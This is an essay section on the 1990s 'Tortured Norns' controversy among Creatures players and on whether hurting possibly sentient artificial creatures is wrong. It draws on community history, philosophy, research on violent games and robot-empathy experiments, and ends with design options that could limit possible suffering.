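AntiNorn began receiving death threats almost as soon as he announced the site. Frauenfelder printed one in which the sender promised to chain AntiNorn to a wall, beat him, inject him with painful chemicals and starve him nearly to death. The sender wrote that he might then know "how the little innocent defenseless norns feel when you abuse them". The threatened punishments closely match what AntiNorn did to norns.

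AntiNorn said he found most of the hate mail just funny but was disturbed that a large majority of the people threatening him were children of 12 to 16. He didn't explain how he knew their ages, and no other source confirms the claim.

A player called Eagle Woman, who coordinated a fan site called the Creatures-United Tribe, started a petition to remove Tortured Norns from the Worldwide Norn Association webring. Each website in the ring linked to the next, so a child browsing pages about cute norns could reach Tortured Norns with one click. Eagle Woman told Frauenfelder that she had about 60 signatures. The ring's owner had not acted on the petition when Frauenfelder wrote about it.

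AntiNorn thought the petition would have done better if its supporters hadn't given people the impression that they wanted his site off the web. He said that Eagle Woman never contacted him, and that he would probably have left the ring if she had asked.

According to the Creatures Wiki, some players tried at various times to get the site taken down by telling its hosts that it broke their rules. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder he was surprised that GeoCities had never contacted him. The complaints may have come later, or GeoCities may have ignored them.

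A protest group called Equal Rights For Norns also formed. Fanlore mentions a "Rights for Norns Society" that grew out of the newsgroup, which may be the same group. Neither wiki gives a membership figure.

These numbers are small for a game with hundreds of thousands of owners. Times Higher Education reported in October 1998 that the game's website was getting about 500,000 hits a week, and the petition had 60 names. AntiNorn nevertheless told Frauenfelder he had learned that most "loving" players were vindictive, hateful people without a firm grip on reality. He couldn't have learned that from his email, because players who didn't care about the site had no reason to write to him.

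The hostility didn't last forever either. In *Anti Norn?*, redhammer asked the newsgroup where AntiNorn's vanished site had gone, and someone replied with the address of an archived copy from August 2000. By then the site had moved to HomeCreatures, which Fanlore describes as a *Creatures* fan site that hosted interviews with the game's makers. Part of the community that had shunned AntiNorn therefore seems to have ended up hosting his site.

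### Harm to norns, to children and to animals

People objected to Tortured Norns for different reasons. The sender of the printed threat was angry on behalf of the norns, which makes sense only if norns can be harmed. According to the Creatures Wiki, the quarrel made players discuss whether norns were alive, a question they may not have focused on before. Grand had already put that question to the newsgroup in 1997, but AntiNorn gave players a case in which the answer seemed to matter.

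Many players were already treating norns as creatures they could lose. Richard describes a funeral set for dead norns, with a gravestone as its icon, and a burial plot for them on the internet. Grand was once showing the game to his mother when his computer crashed and two norns were lost. She cried when he explained that they were gone. In a post preserved in Creatures Wiki's *Steve Grand*, he called her reaction the best sign he'd ever had that the program was on the right track. The computer scientist Elliott (1997) had already suggested, in *The mad scientists at work*, that the game raised ethical questions about how attached people become to their creatures and how they feel when the creatures die, "especially from neglect".

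Eagle Woman's complaint, she told Frauenfelder, was that children who entered the site through the webring were subject to "emotional child abuse". This could be true even if norns feel nothing, just as a film can frighten a child although nobody in it is hurt.

There is a little evidence that children found the site. In 2021 a Reddit user called SplurgyA retold the episode on a forum about quarrels among hobbyists, and former players replied with their memories. One had been a child when Slave was available and hadn't known enough to treat her. Another had played *Docking Station*, the 2001 online add-on in which norns could arrive from strangers' computers, and was "far too scared" to let another one in after finding out about Tortured Norns. These are two people's recollections after twenty years, and neither amounts to abuse, but they show that the worry had some basis.

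A third group was more concerned about animals than about norns' rights. According to the Creatures Wiki, its members feared that abusing a norn was a substitute for abusing a pet, and that it would desensitise people and make them more likely to hurt living animals. They pointed out that violent criminals have often started by abusing animals. It doesn't follow that most people who abuse animals become violent criminals, and the pattern is even weaker evidence about people who abuse norns.

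The wiki is also weaker evidence for this argument than for the rest of the story. An earlier version of the Creatures Wiki entry describes the threats, the protest group and the complaints to hosts, but doesn't mention cruelty to animals. Somebody added the passage on cruelty later without citing any of the newsgroup posts. The discussion may well have taken place, but the entry is poor evidence of how many people joined in or exactly what they said in the 1990s.

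### Rescuers and defenders of free play

Several other players downloaded AntiNorn's norns, nursed them back to health and offered them for adoption on their own sites. AntiNorn said that quite a few players had learned advanced skills such as genetics to do this, and that he'd had interesting conversations with some of them and learned a few things himself.

Players who rescued Slave could treat the poison in her blood, but her alcohol problem was genetic, so she passed it on to her offspring. AntiNorn gloated that norn lovers had "unwittingly mated" her and so had tortured generations of newborns themselves. In SplurgyA's retelling, breeders who hadn't kept backups found their prized bloodlines full of norns that staggered about, passed out and died of alcohol-related diseases. If this happened at all, players who were trying to be kind caused some of the longest-lasting harm. But the number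 of breeders affected is unknown, and both AntiNorn and SplurgyA may have exaggerated to tell a good story.

According to the Creatures Wiki, the players who worried about animal cruelty accepted that people could play however they liked. They objected only to children's unrestricted access to websites about norn abuse, which parents' blocking software might let through because *Creatures* was just a game. AntiNorn could still have tortured norns at home, and even published the results behind some kind of barrier, without going against this objection.

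The most developed defence of norn torture came long after the quarrel, in a player's *My Thoughts On Norn Torture* (2011). The player considered norns alive and thought they suffered when hurt, but didn't think torturing them was wrong. On this view, most of the harm of torture is the trauma it leaves, and norns can't be traumatised. They can learn that an action has bad results, but not to dread a sound or place that has come before pain, as a dog or a person would. They also never come to see the world as fair, so torture can't destroy that belief. Once a norn has calmed down, it is no more distressed than one that has only been treated kindly.

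The first part of this argument agrees with what is known of the norn's brain, which doesn't attach value to signs of coming harm. But the argument works better for slaps than for Slave. Her trouble was ongoing rather than a memory, because her body kept producing it, and her offspring had it from birth. The player also accepts that norns suffer at the time, but sees no problem with that, since they also suffer when they eat something rotten. Many people would think it matters whether the suffering is accidental or arranged by a player for fun.

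### What the makers said

Grand had expected some players to abuse norns. In an early note on the idea of norns, which the Creatures Wiki quotes, he imagined a product for everyone, including a naturalist who would study them, a granny who would dress them up and "a complete b\*\*\*ard to butcher mercilessly". Players probably hadn't seen the note during the quarrel, because it seems to come from the unpublished design documents that Grand put online later. TreeSprite (2003) announced their release to fans in *Steve Grand's Creatures Archive!*.

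The company, then called CyberLife, kept quiet. AntiNorn told Frauenfelder that the company had never approached him. Grand later gave one reason for his own silence in *Creation*, his book about the game, in a passage that Creatures Wiki reproduces. He had been "so pleased" about the site because he wanted the game to make people think about life, and the site made them ask whether mistreating norns was really cruel. But he was afraid of upsetting customers, so he didn't say this in public while he represented the company, which he left at the end of 1999.

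Grand believed AntiNorn had made the site as a joke. He had expected some reaction, though not such a hostile one, and he noted that much of the hate mail showed more regard for the norns than for the life of "this one human being". The rehabilitation centers pleased him more. He thought the people who ran them might be overreacting, but he was glad they regarded norns as highly as natural forms of life.

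The same wiki page quotes another, undated remark by Grand and presents it as a different attitude. He said that the game allows players to do horrible things to norns but doesn't encourage it, and that anyone who does something disgusting to a norn while willing to believe it is in some sense alive "is probably sick". I don't see a contradiction between the two passages, because "probably sick" applies only to people who are willing to believe that the norn is in some sense alive.

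 Grand was condemning people who think they are hurting a living thing and carry on, and he took AntiNorn for a joker.

### Tamagotchis, Sims and virtual fish

Neglected Tamagotchis caused more grief than anger. Owners set up online graveyards for them, and some schools banned the toy because children kept checking on it in class. A Tamagotchi can die because its owner was busy that day, so its death looks like an accident. Nobody could download someone else's dying pet, either. Richard counted the neglect of a norn as a kind of "psychic violence", but she regarded the Tamagotchi as much more primitive, without the norn's capacity to develop a character.

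Players of *The Sims* have swapped ways of killing their Sims since the first game, most famously by taking the ladder out of the swimming pool. They mostly tell these stories as jokes. One person who replied to SplurgyA's post complained only that torturing Sims was boring. Differences in how the creatures were simulated can't alone explain why players reacted differently to the abuse of norns, since few players of either game knew much about the simulation. But the makers of *Creatures* had told buyers that norns were alive, and AntiNorn showed the norns he abused to people who had spent months raising their own. A player who drowns a Sim usually does it in private, in a game that includes gravestones and ghosts for dead Sims.

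People have also defended other virtual animals. Another commenter remembered running a website in childhood with a little sister. It offered *Petz* animals for adoption and had an "anti abuse" page. A third disliked *Black and White* because the player trains the creature by hitting it until it has bruises.

The artist Myron Krueger met the opposite reaction to his installation *Critter*, in which a friendly artificial creature follows a visitor's image around a screen. According to Richard, young male visitors were so determined to destroy the creature that Krueger had to program a way to do it. When they squashed the Critter, it burst and came back a moment later.

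Among large organisations, the animal rights group PETA probably came closest to Eagle Woman's campaign when it protested inside *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a 2020 game in which players catch fish and give them to a museum. Global News' *PETA protests against fake fish museum in 'Animal Crossing' video game* reports that the group shared footage of characters demonstrating outside the museum, although the game doesn't kill the fish. PETA campaigns for real animals, so it was presumably concerned about the example the game sets. That puts it closer to the players who worried about pets than to those who worried about norns.

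### How people remember it

*My Thoughts On Norn Torture* reports that by 2011 AntiNorn had left, other torturers were still active but much less vocal, and the "norn rights" people had mostly gone silent. Fanlore now describes AntiNorn as perhaps one of the community's first trolls, which implies that his real targets were the other players rather than the norns.

The comments on SplurgyA's retelling suggest that sympathies have shifted, at least among people who read about old internet quarrels. Several commenters found the torture disturbing, but one called the death threats ridiculous, since the pain was only simulated. A programmer who had worked on a Mac version of one of the games, probably *Creatures 2*, thought the issue was whether someone gets a rush from inflicting pain on anything, virtual or not, rather than whether norns were real creatures. Someone else expected future machines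 to divide people in the same way, into those who treat them as persons and those who abuse them because they aren't persons but still react.

The subject reached a much larger audience in 2025 through "Plaything", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In it, a 1990s games journalist becomes devoted to the Thronglets, small creatures in an unreleased game, and kills a man for torturing them. Pocket Gamer connects the Thronglets with *Creatures*, which the series' writer, Charlie Brooker, covered when he was a games journalist. There is no evidence that he had AntiNorn in mind, though the killing is roughly what the angriest letter writers had threatened. Netflix released a playable version of the game and advertised it as a Tamagotchi gone wrong that turns into "a personality test for humankind".

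Grand writes in *Ooh, apparently I'm still alive!* that he learned of the connection when he came across a Guardian article comparing him to the programmer in the episode. He hadn't seen the episode because he doesn't have Netflix.

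## Whether hurting such creatures is wrong

Slapping a norn could be wrong because the norn suffers, because of the attitude behind the slap, or because of the slap's effects on people. The last two reasons could apply even if the norn feels nothing. AntiNorn's critics used all three arguments, often at once, and each needs different evidence.

### Harm to the creature

Neely (2019), in *The Ethics of Choice in Single-Player Video Games*, ties moral standing to having interests, such as an interest in avoiding pain. She compares game characters to characters in dreams, which have no interests and so can't be harmed. The comparison suits a scripted character better than a norn. Slapping a norn actually changes a network in the computer, even though no animal is struck, and calling the game fiction doesn't settle whether that change could be bad for anyone.

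Since nobody knows whether norns feel, one approach is to multiply the possible harm by its probability. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, describe a simple utilitarian view that weighs suffering by its intensity, duration and probability. For norns, this gives

expected harm = *p* × *N* × *h* × *i*

where *p* is the probability that norns feel, *N* is the number of abused norns, *h* is the hours of abuse each one gets, and *i* is how bad an hour of abuse would be for a norn compared with an hour of beating for a dog.

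All the figures that follow are assumptions. Suppose that players ran three million norns and abused 1% of them, or 30,000, for two hours each. Suppose also that an hour of abuse would be a tenth as bad for a norn as for a dog. If norns feel, the total is 30,000 × 2 × 0.1 = 6,000 dog-hours. The expected harm then depends on *p*:

| Probability that norns feel | Expected harm, as time spent beating a dog |
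|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 600 hours |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 22 seconds |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.02 seconds |

The second row uses the illustrative chance of sentience from the discussion of consciousness. On its figures, all the norn abuse in the world is about as bad as beating one dog for an afternoon, and one player abusing one norn for two hours is about as bad as beating that dog for a third of a second.

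The other three figures could easily be wrong too. If each were ten times too low, the total would be a thousand times higher. That is still far less than the difference between the first and last rows of the table, which is a factor of 100 million, and there is no agreed way to choose between those rows. Tomasik's moral weights for simple creatures are just as hard to choose.

The 30,000 norns share nearly the same design, so probably either almost all of them feel or none do. A chance of 1 in 2,000 therefore doesn't mean that 15 of them suffer. The three hours are an average of a very likely zero and a very unlikely 6,000 hours, and people who especially want to avoid disasters may give the 6,000 hours extra weight.

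This method also lets a very unlikely harm outweigh a likelier one if it is repeated often enough. Suppose players have squashed a trillion Goombas, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of feeling the equivalent of one second of a dog's beating. The expected harm is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If norns have a one-in-a-million chance of feeling, Mario players have done far more expected harm than all the norn torturers together. Anyone who finds that absurd could ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but would then have to decide whether norns fall below it.

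Even a very small expected harm is a reason not to torture a norn for fun, because the player could have just as much fun some other way. But such a weak reason would hardly justify banning the game, and it certainly wouldn't justify threatening a person.

People who think in terms of rights may reject the multiplication. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel give the example of a duty never to torture a human being, whatever good might come of it. Such a duty would protect norns only if they had rights, and it isn't clear what the duty requires when there is only a tiny chance that they do.

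Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think that creators and owners plausibly have special obligations, as parents have to children and owners to pets, because they put the creature in a position of dependence that it never agreed to. A player might argue nearly the opposite, that a norn has no grounds for complaint because it wouldn't exist if the player hadn't hatched it. On Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's view, being the owner makes the abuse worse, but only if norns have moral claims in the first place.

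Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also take seriously the idea that life has value even if it feels nothing. They suggest that we wouldn't destroy microbes on another planet as casually as we kill bacteria with antibiotics, perhaps because alien microbes would be unique and remarkable. This is a better argument for preserving norns than for being gentle with them. It might be a reason to keep the last copy of a rare breed, but slapping a norn doesn't make it less remarkable.

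### Cruelty without a victim

Hurting something that can't suffer may still express a vice or encourage habits that later affect how someone treats people or animals. Evidence about players' later behavior can test the claim about habits, but it can't settle whether the act expresses a vice.

The philosopher Christopher Bartel argues in a 2020 post on the blog Aesthetics for Birds that we can criticise an act for the attitude it expresses. He imagines burning a photograph of his grandfather. There is nothing wrong with this if he is just getting rid of clutter, but if he does it out of malice towards his grandfather, we can criticise the malice even though the photograph feels nothing. Bartel applies this to players of *Red Dead Redemption 2* who posted videos of themselves beating up a campaigner for women's votes, with titles such as "Beating up annoying feminist". He argues that the attitude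 they expressed was real even though the beating was fictional.

One reader replied that the problem was publishing the act, and that burning a picture alone at home might be harmless. Bartel answered that publishing adds a second wrong, but that a private player can still have a bad attitude. Another reader imagined learning that a friend had secretly modified a game and spent over 1,000 hours killing copies of him. That would be more disturbing than the same joke played openly at a party.

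Bartel's argument is harder to apply to norns because a norn isn't a picture of any real animal. It would clearly apply to a player who named a norn after an ex-wife and beat it every night, and least to one who slaps a norn to stop it eating weeds. Players who treat a norn as a stand-in for a pet or a small child fall in between, but the act alone doesn't show whether a player is doing that. If AntiNorn's real targets were the owners of "cutesy" websites, then his attitude towards those owners was the one to criticise.

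Players who hurt norns because they believe norns feel are blameworthy even if the act symbolizes nothing. They are like someone who stabs a shop dummy in the dark, thinking it is a person, and only by luck hurts nobody.

Coghlan and Sparrow suggest in *You wouldn't hit a dog, so why kill one in Minecraft* (The Conversation, 2020) that violence against virtual animals may be worse than violence against virtual humans, because society already treats many real animals as disposable and mostly ignores their suffering. Games can make this indifference seem normal. In *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, the player's companions approve or disapprove of many actions, but they don't react when the player harms a peaceful wild animal. *Red Dead Redemption*, by contrast, takes away as much "honour" for killing the player's horse as for killing an innocent person.

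This argument applies less to *Creatures* than to games in which animals are a source of meat and leather. Looking after norns is the main activity in *Creatures*, so they are far from disposable. Coghlan and Sparrow suggest that designers think about how they portray animals and that scientists study the effects. They don't want to ban or boycott games.

Many players who hurt creatures in games do so without malice. Bartel accepts that people choose violence in games for the challenge, for its novelty or simply to win, and he sees nothing wrong with a player who reluctantly kills a saintly character to get a valuable item. Neely adds that games let people explore moral choices. A player can do something cruel, see what follows, and reload an earlier save to try something kinder. Someone might starve a norn once for this reason and learn something about neglect. But if norns feel, reloading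 doesn't undo the harm, because the norn has already gone hungry.

Games can also make players reflect on what they have done. *Video Games Do Guilt Better Than Any Other Art* (Nautilus, 2017) describes one player who felt guilty for not looking after a cat in *NetHack*, and another who felt guilty when her family in *The Sims* neglected their baby and it died. These are anecdotes from the writer's friends, but they show that players who treat a character badly aren't always indifferent to it.

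Neely considers an act in a game wrong if it makes the player less ethical. She doubts that players can always tell when this is happening, so "I know it's only a game" is a weaker defence than it sounds. A player who knows that nothing real is being hurt may still misjudge how the game affects them.

Even if cruelty to a norn counts against a player, kindness to one may not count in the player's favour. The philosopher Robert Sparrow suggested this asymmetry for robots, and *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes the first experiment on whether observers judge people this way. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh replied that virtue and vice should be treated alike, since both take practical understanding. To harm a robot on purpose, for example, you have to know its weak points. AntiNorn and the players who rescued his norns all needed to understand norn genetics, which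 fits Coeckelbergh's point.

### Does violent play make people violent?

The claim about habits has been hard to establish even for video game violence against people. *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people over time. Those who played violent games more became slightly more aggressive, with a standardised effect of about 0.11. The effect fell to about 0.08 when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the young people. If aggression scores typically varied by 10 points, a typical difference in violent play would predict aggression 0.8 points higher.

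Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) combined 28 samples, totaling about 21,000 young people, and found a correlation of 0.06 between violent games and aggression. That would explain less than half of one percent of the variation in aggression, which they considered too small to matter. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019) surveyed about 1,000 British teenagers, asked their carers about the teenagers' behavior, and found no link between that behavior and violent games.

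Surveys like these can't fully separate the effects of games from the kinds of people who choose them. Kühn and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by assigning adults to play *Grand Theft Auto V*, *The Sims 3* or no game every day for two months. Playing *Grand Theft Auto V* didn't make people more aggressive. *The Sims 3* was the non-violent comparison, although players can starve their characters in it. Presumably few spent much of the study doing so.

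Overall, any effect on aggression seems small and could be zero. None of these studies separately examined violence against virtual animals, and they measured aggression towards people, not cruelty to pets. They therefore don't show whether someone who beats norns will go on to beat dogs.

Research on robots hasn't established whether beating them up makes people more violent. A researcher writing in BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* had found links between people's empathy and how they treated a robot, but explained that these don't answer the question. People with little empathy might simply be rougher with both robots and animals. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, also describe the evidence for a link between harming robots and violence as scarce.

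### How people react to artificial victims

There is much better evidence that artificial victims upset people. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, adapted a famous study in which volunteers thought they were giving a stranger electric shocks. The 34 volunteers in the new version knew that the victim was a computer-generated woman. They gave her a word test and were told to give her a stronger shock after each wrong answer, up to 20 shocks. One group saw and heard her complain and eventually demand to stop. The other group received her answers as text, with no protests.

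| Measure | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop early | 12 | 1 |
| Average heart rate, before the test and near its end | 70 and 78 | 78 and 79 |
| Typical wait before punishing her for silence near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Two people in the first group admitted they had stressed the right answers to help the woman. The groups were small and differed in two ways at once, so we can't tell whether seeing her or hearing her protests mattered more. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well, although this didn't make a significant difference.

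A robot got less sympathy in a similar test. Every participant gave it the maximum shock of 450 volts, according to *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (2018). Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, concluded that people are less concerned about abusing robots than about abusing other people.

The experiment closest to norn abuse used Pleo, a small robot dinosaur sold as a pet. In *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot* (2013), Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues showed people one video of someone treating Pleo kindly and another of someone torturing it. According to *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013), 40 people took part. They were more physically aroused during the torture video, felt worse after it and were concerned for the robot. Some had spent ten minutes with Pleo beforehand,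 but this made no difference. Some players spent months raising norns, so this result doesn't show that attachment is unimportant.

In a follow-up, 14 people watched videos of a human, a robot and an object while in a brain scanner. Affection towards the human and the robot produced similar activity in regions involved in emotion, but abuse of the human seemed to cause more concern than abuse of the robot. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded the brain waves of 15 adults looking at pictures of human and robot hands, some with a finger being cut by a knife. An early part of the brain response was stronger for painful pictures only when the hand was human, though the difference between the hands fell just short of statistical significance. A later part was stronger for painful pictures of either hand.

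People also judge the abuser. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 video clips of people mistreating a human or a robot in identical ways, and found no significant difference in how moral participants thought the two kinds of abuse were. Wieringa and colleagues had 429 people in one experiment and 677 in another read about a robot called George. In some versions the man responsible for George oiled the robot's circuits, and in others he stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Readers thought the man who stabbed George was much less likely to be kind or helpful in general. This may explain some of the anger at AntiNorn, but it doesn't show that people who mistreat robots really are less kind or helpful.

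### Why our distress tells us little about the creature

A strong feeling that hurting a norn is wrong doesn't show that the norn can feel anything. None of the volunteers in Slater's study thought the virtual woman was real, but many were still upset. While preparing the experiment, Slater and colleagues also tried a version in which she showed no discomfort. One of the three people who tested it thought he saw discomfort anyway and felt uneasy about continuing.

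In the experiments with George, readers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that he could feel pain. Among those who had read that George had no emotional abilities, the average rating rose from 1.84 to 2.09 in the first experiment and from 1.34 to 1.57 in the second when the story included abuse. The effect was small, and most readers still doubted that he could feel pain, but the abuse raised the ratings even though the description of his abilities was the same. Pictures of a beaten norn might likewise make players more confident that norns suffer, even if the pictures contain no new information about how norns work.

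Displays of distress also change what people do. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports on experiments in which participants chose between shaking a robot and doing a boring task. They were willing to shake a silent robot but chose the boring task if the robot cried.

People's distress at seeing a creature hurt is poor evidence that the creature feels anything. If they are responding to a face and a cry, which a designer can add to any character, their distress is about equally likely whether or not the creature has feelings. A lack of distress is also poor evidence, since a creature that suffered silently would upset nobody. Sometimes people react to behavior that is evidence of feeling, such as an animal repeatedly choosing a painkiller, but their distress adds nothing to that evidence.

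People's distress still matters because people certainly do feel. Children may need particular care. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom studied 415 participants in three developmental experiments and 156 adults in another. They found that children generally thought robots had mental lives and moral standing, but tended to deny that robots could feel as they got older. A young child who finds a page of tortured norns may therefore take it much more literally than an adult.

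### What designers could change

Designers can avoid making a creature seem more or less sensitive than it probably is. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend an "Emotional Alignment Design Policy", under which artificial systems should draw emotional reactions that fit their moral status. For *Creatures*, this might have meant leaving "real feelings" off the box and making the norns' cries less pitiful. Such changes would have made the game less appealing, since much of its appeal comes from players' attachment to their norns. It is also hard to know which reaction fits a creature whose chance of feeling might be one in ten or one in a billion.

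A limit on Punishment would address the possible suffering itself. In the earlier example, a slap produced 30 units of Punishment, and two slaps were enough to put a norn off pushing a weed. With a limit of 60 units a minute, a player could still teach that lesson, but a hundred slaps in ten minutes would produce at most 600 units instead of 3,000. The game would usually lose little, though a stubborn animal might never learn, and a norn with several dangerous habits would take longer to train. The limit would not change the level of pain, so designers who suspect that pain is what the creature feels would have to limit that too.

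Lasting pain that the creature can't escape is the worst case on most views. Designers could limit it by making a norn faint after a few minutes of severe pain, or by having the program pause the norn and ask the player what to do. Ordinary sleep wouldn't be enough, because a sleeping norn processes its instincts and some of them involve Punishment. The protection would have to be part of the program itself, because a mutation or a player with the Genetics Kit could remove it from the norn's genes. Players would lose some of the freedom to experiment that made the game interesting, and nursing a sick norn would feel less urgent if it could no longer suffer for long.

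A more drastic choice is not to build such creatures. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel advise against making artificial beings if it is unclear whether they deserve as much moral consideration as humans. Norns are too simple for that to be a serious question, so developers following this advice could still have made *Creatures*. But they might one day have to give up a successor entirely, if Grand or someone else managed to build the imaginative creatures he has been working towards.

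Designers could instead make a creature that enjoys whatever players do to it. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry that designers will be tempted to do this with human-level machines, making ones that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. The worry is less serious for a norn because it has no self-respect. But a norn that found slaps rewarding would keep doing whatever it had been slapped for, so the player would need another way to stop it from eating poisonous plants.
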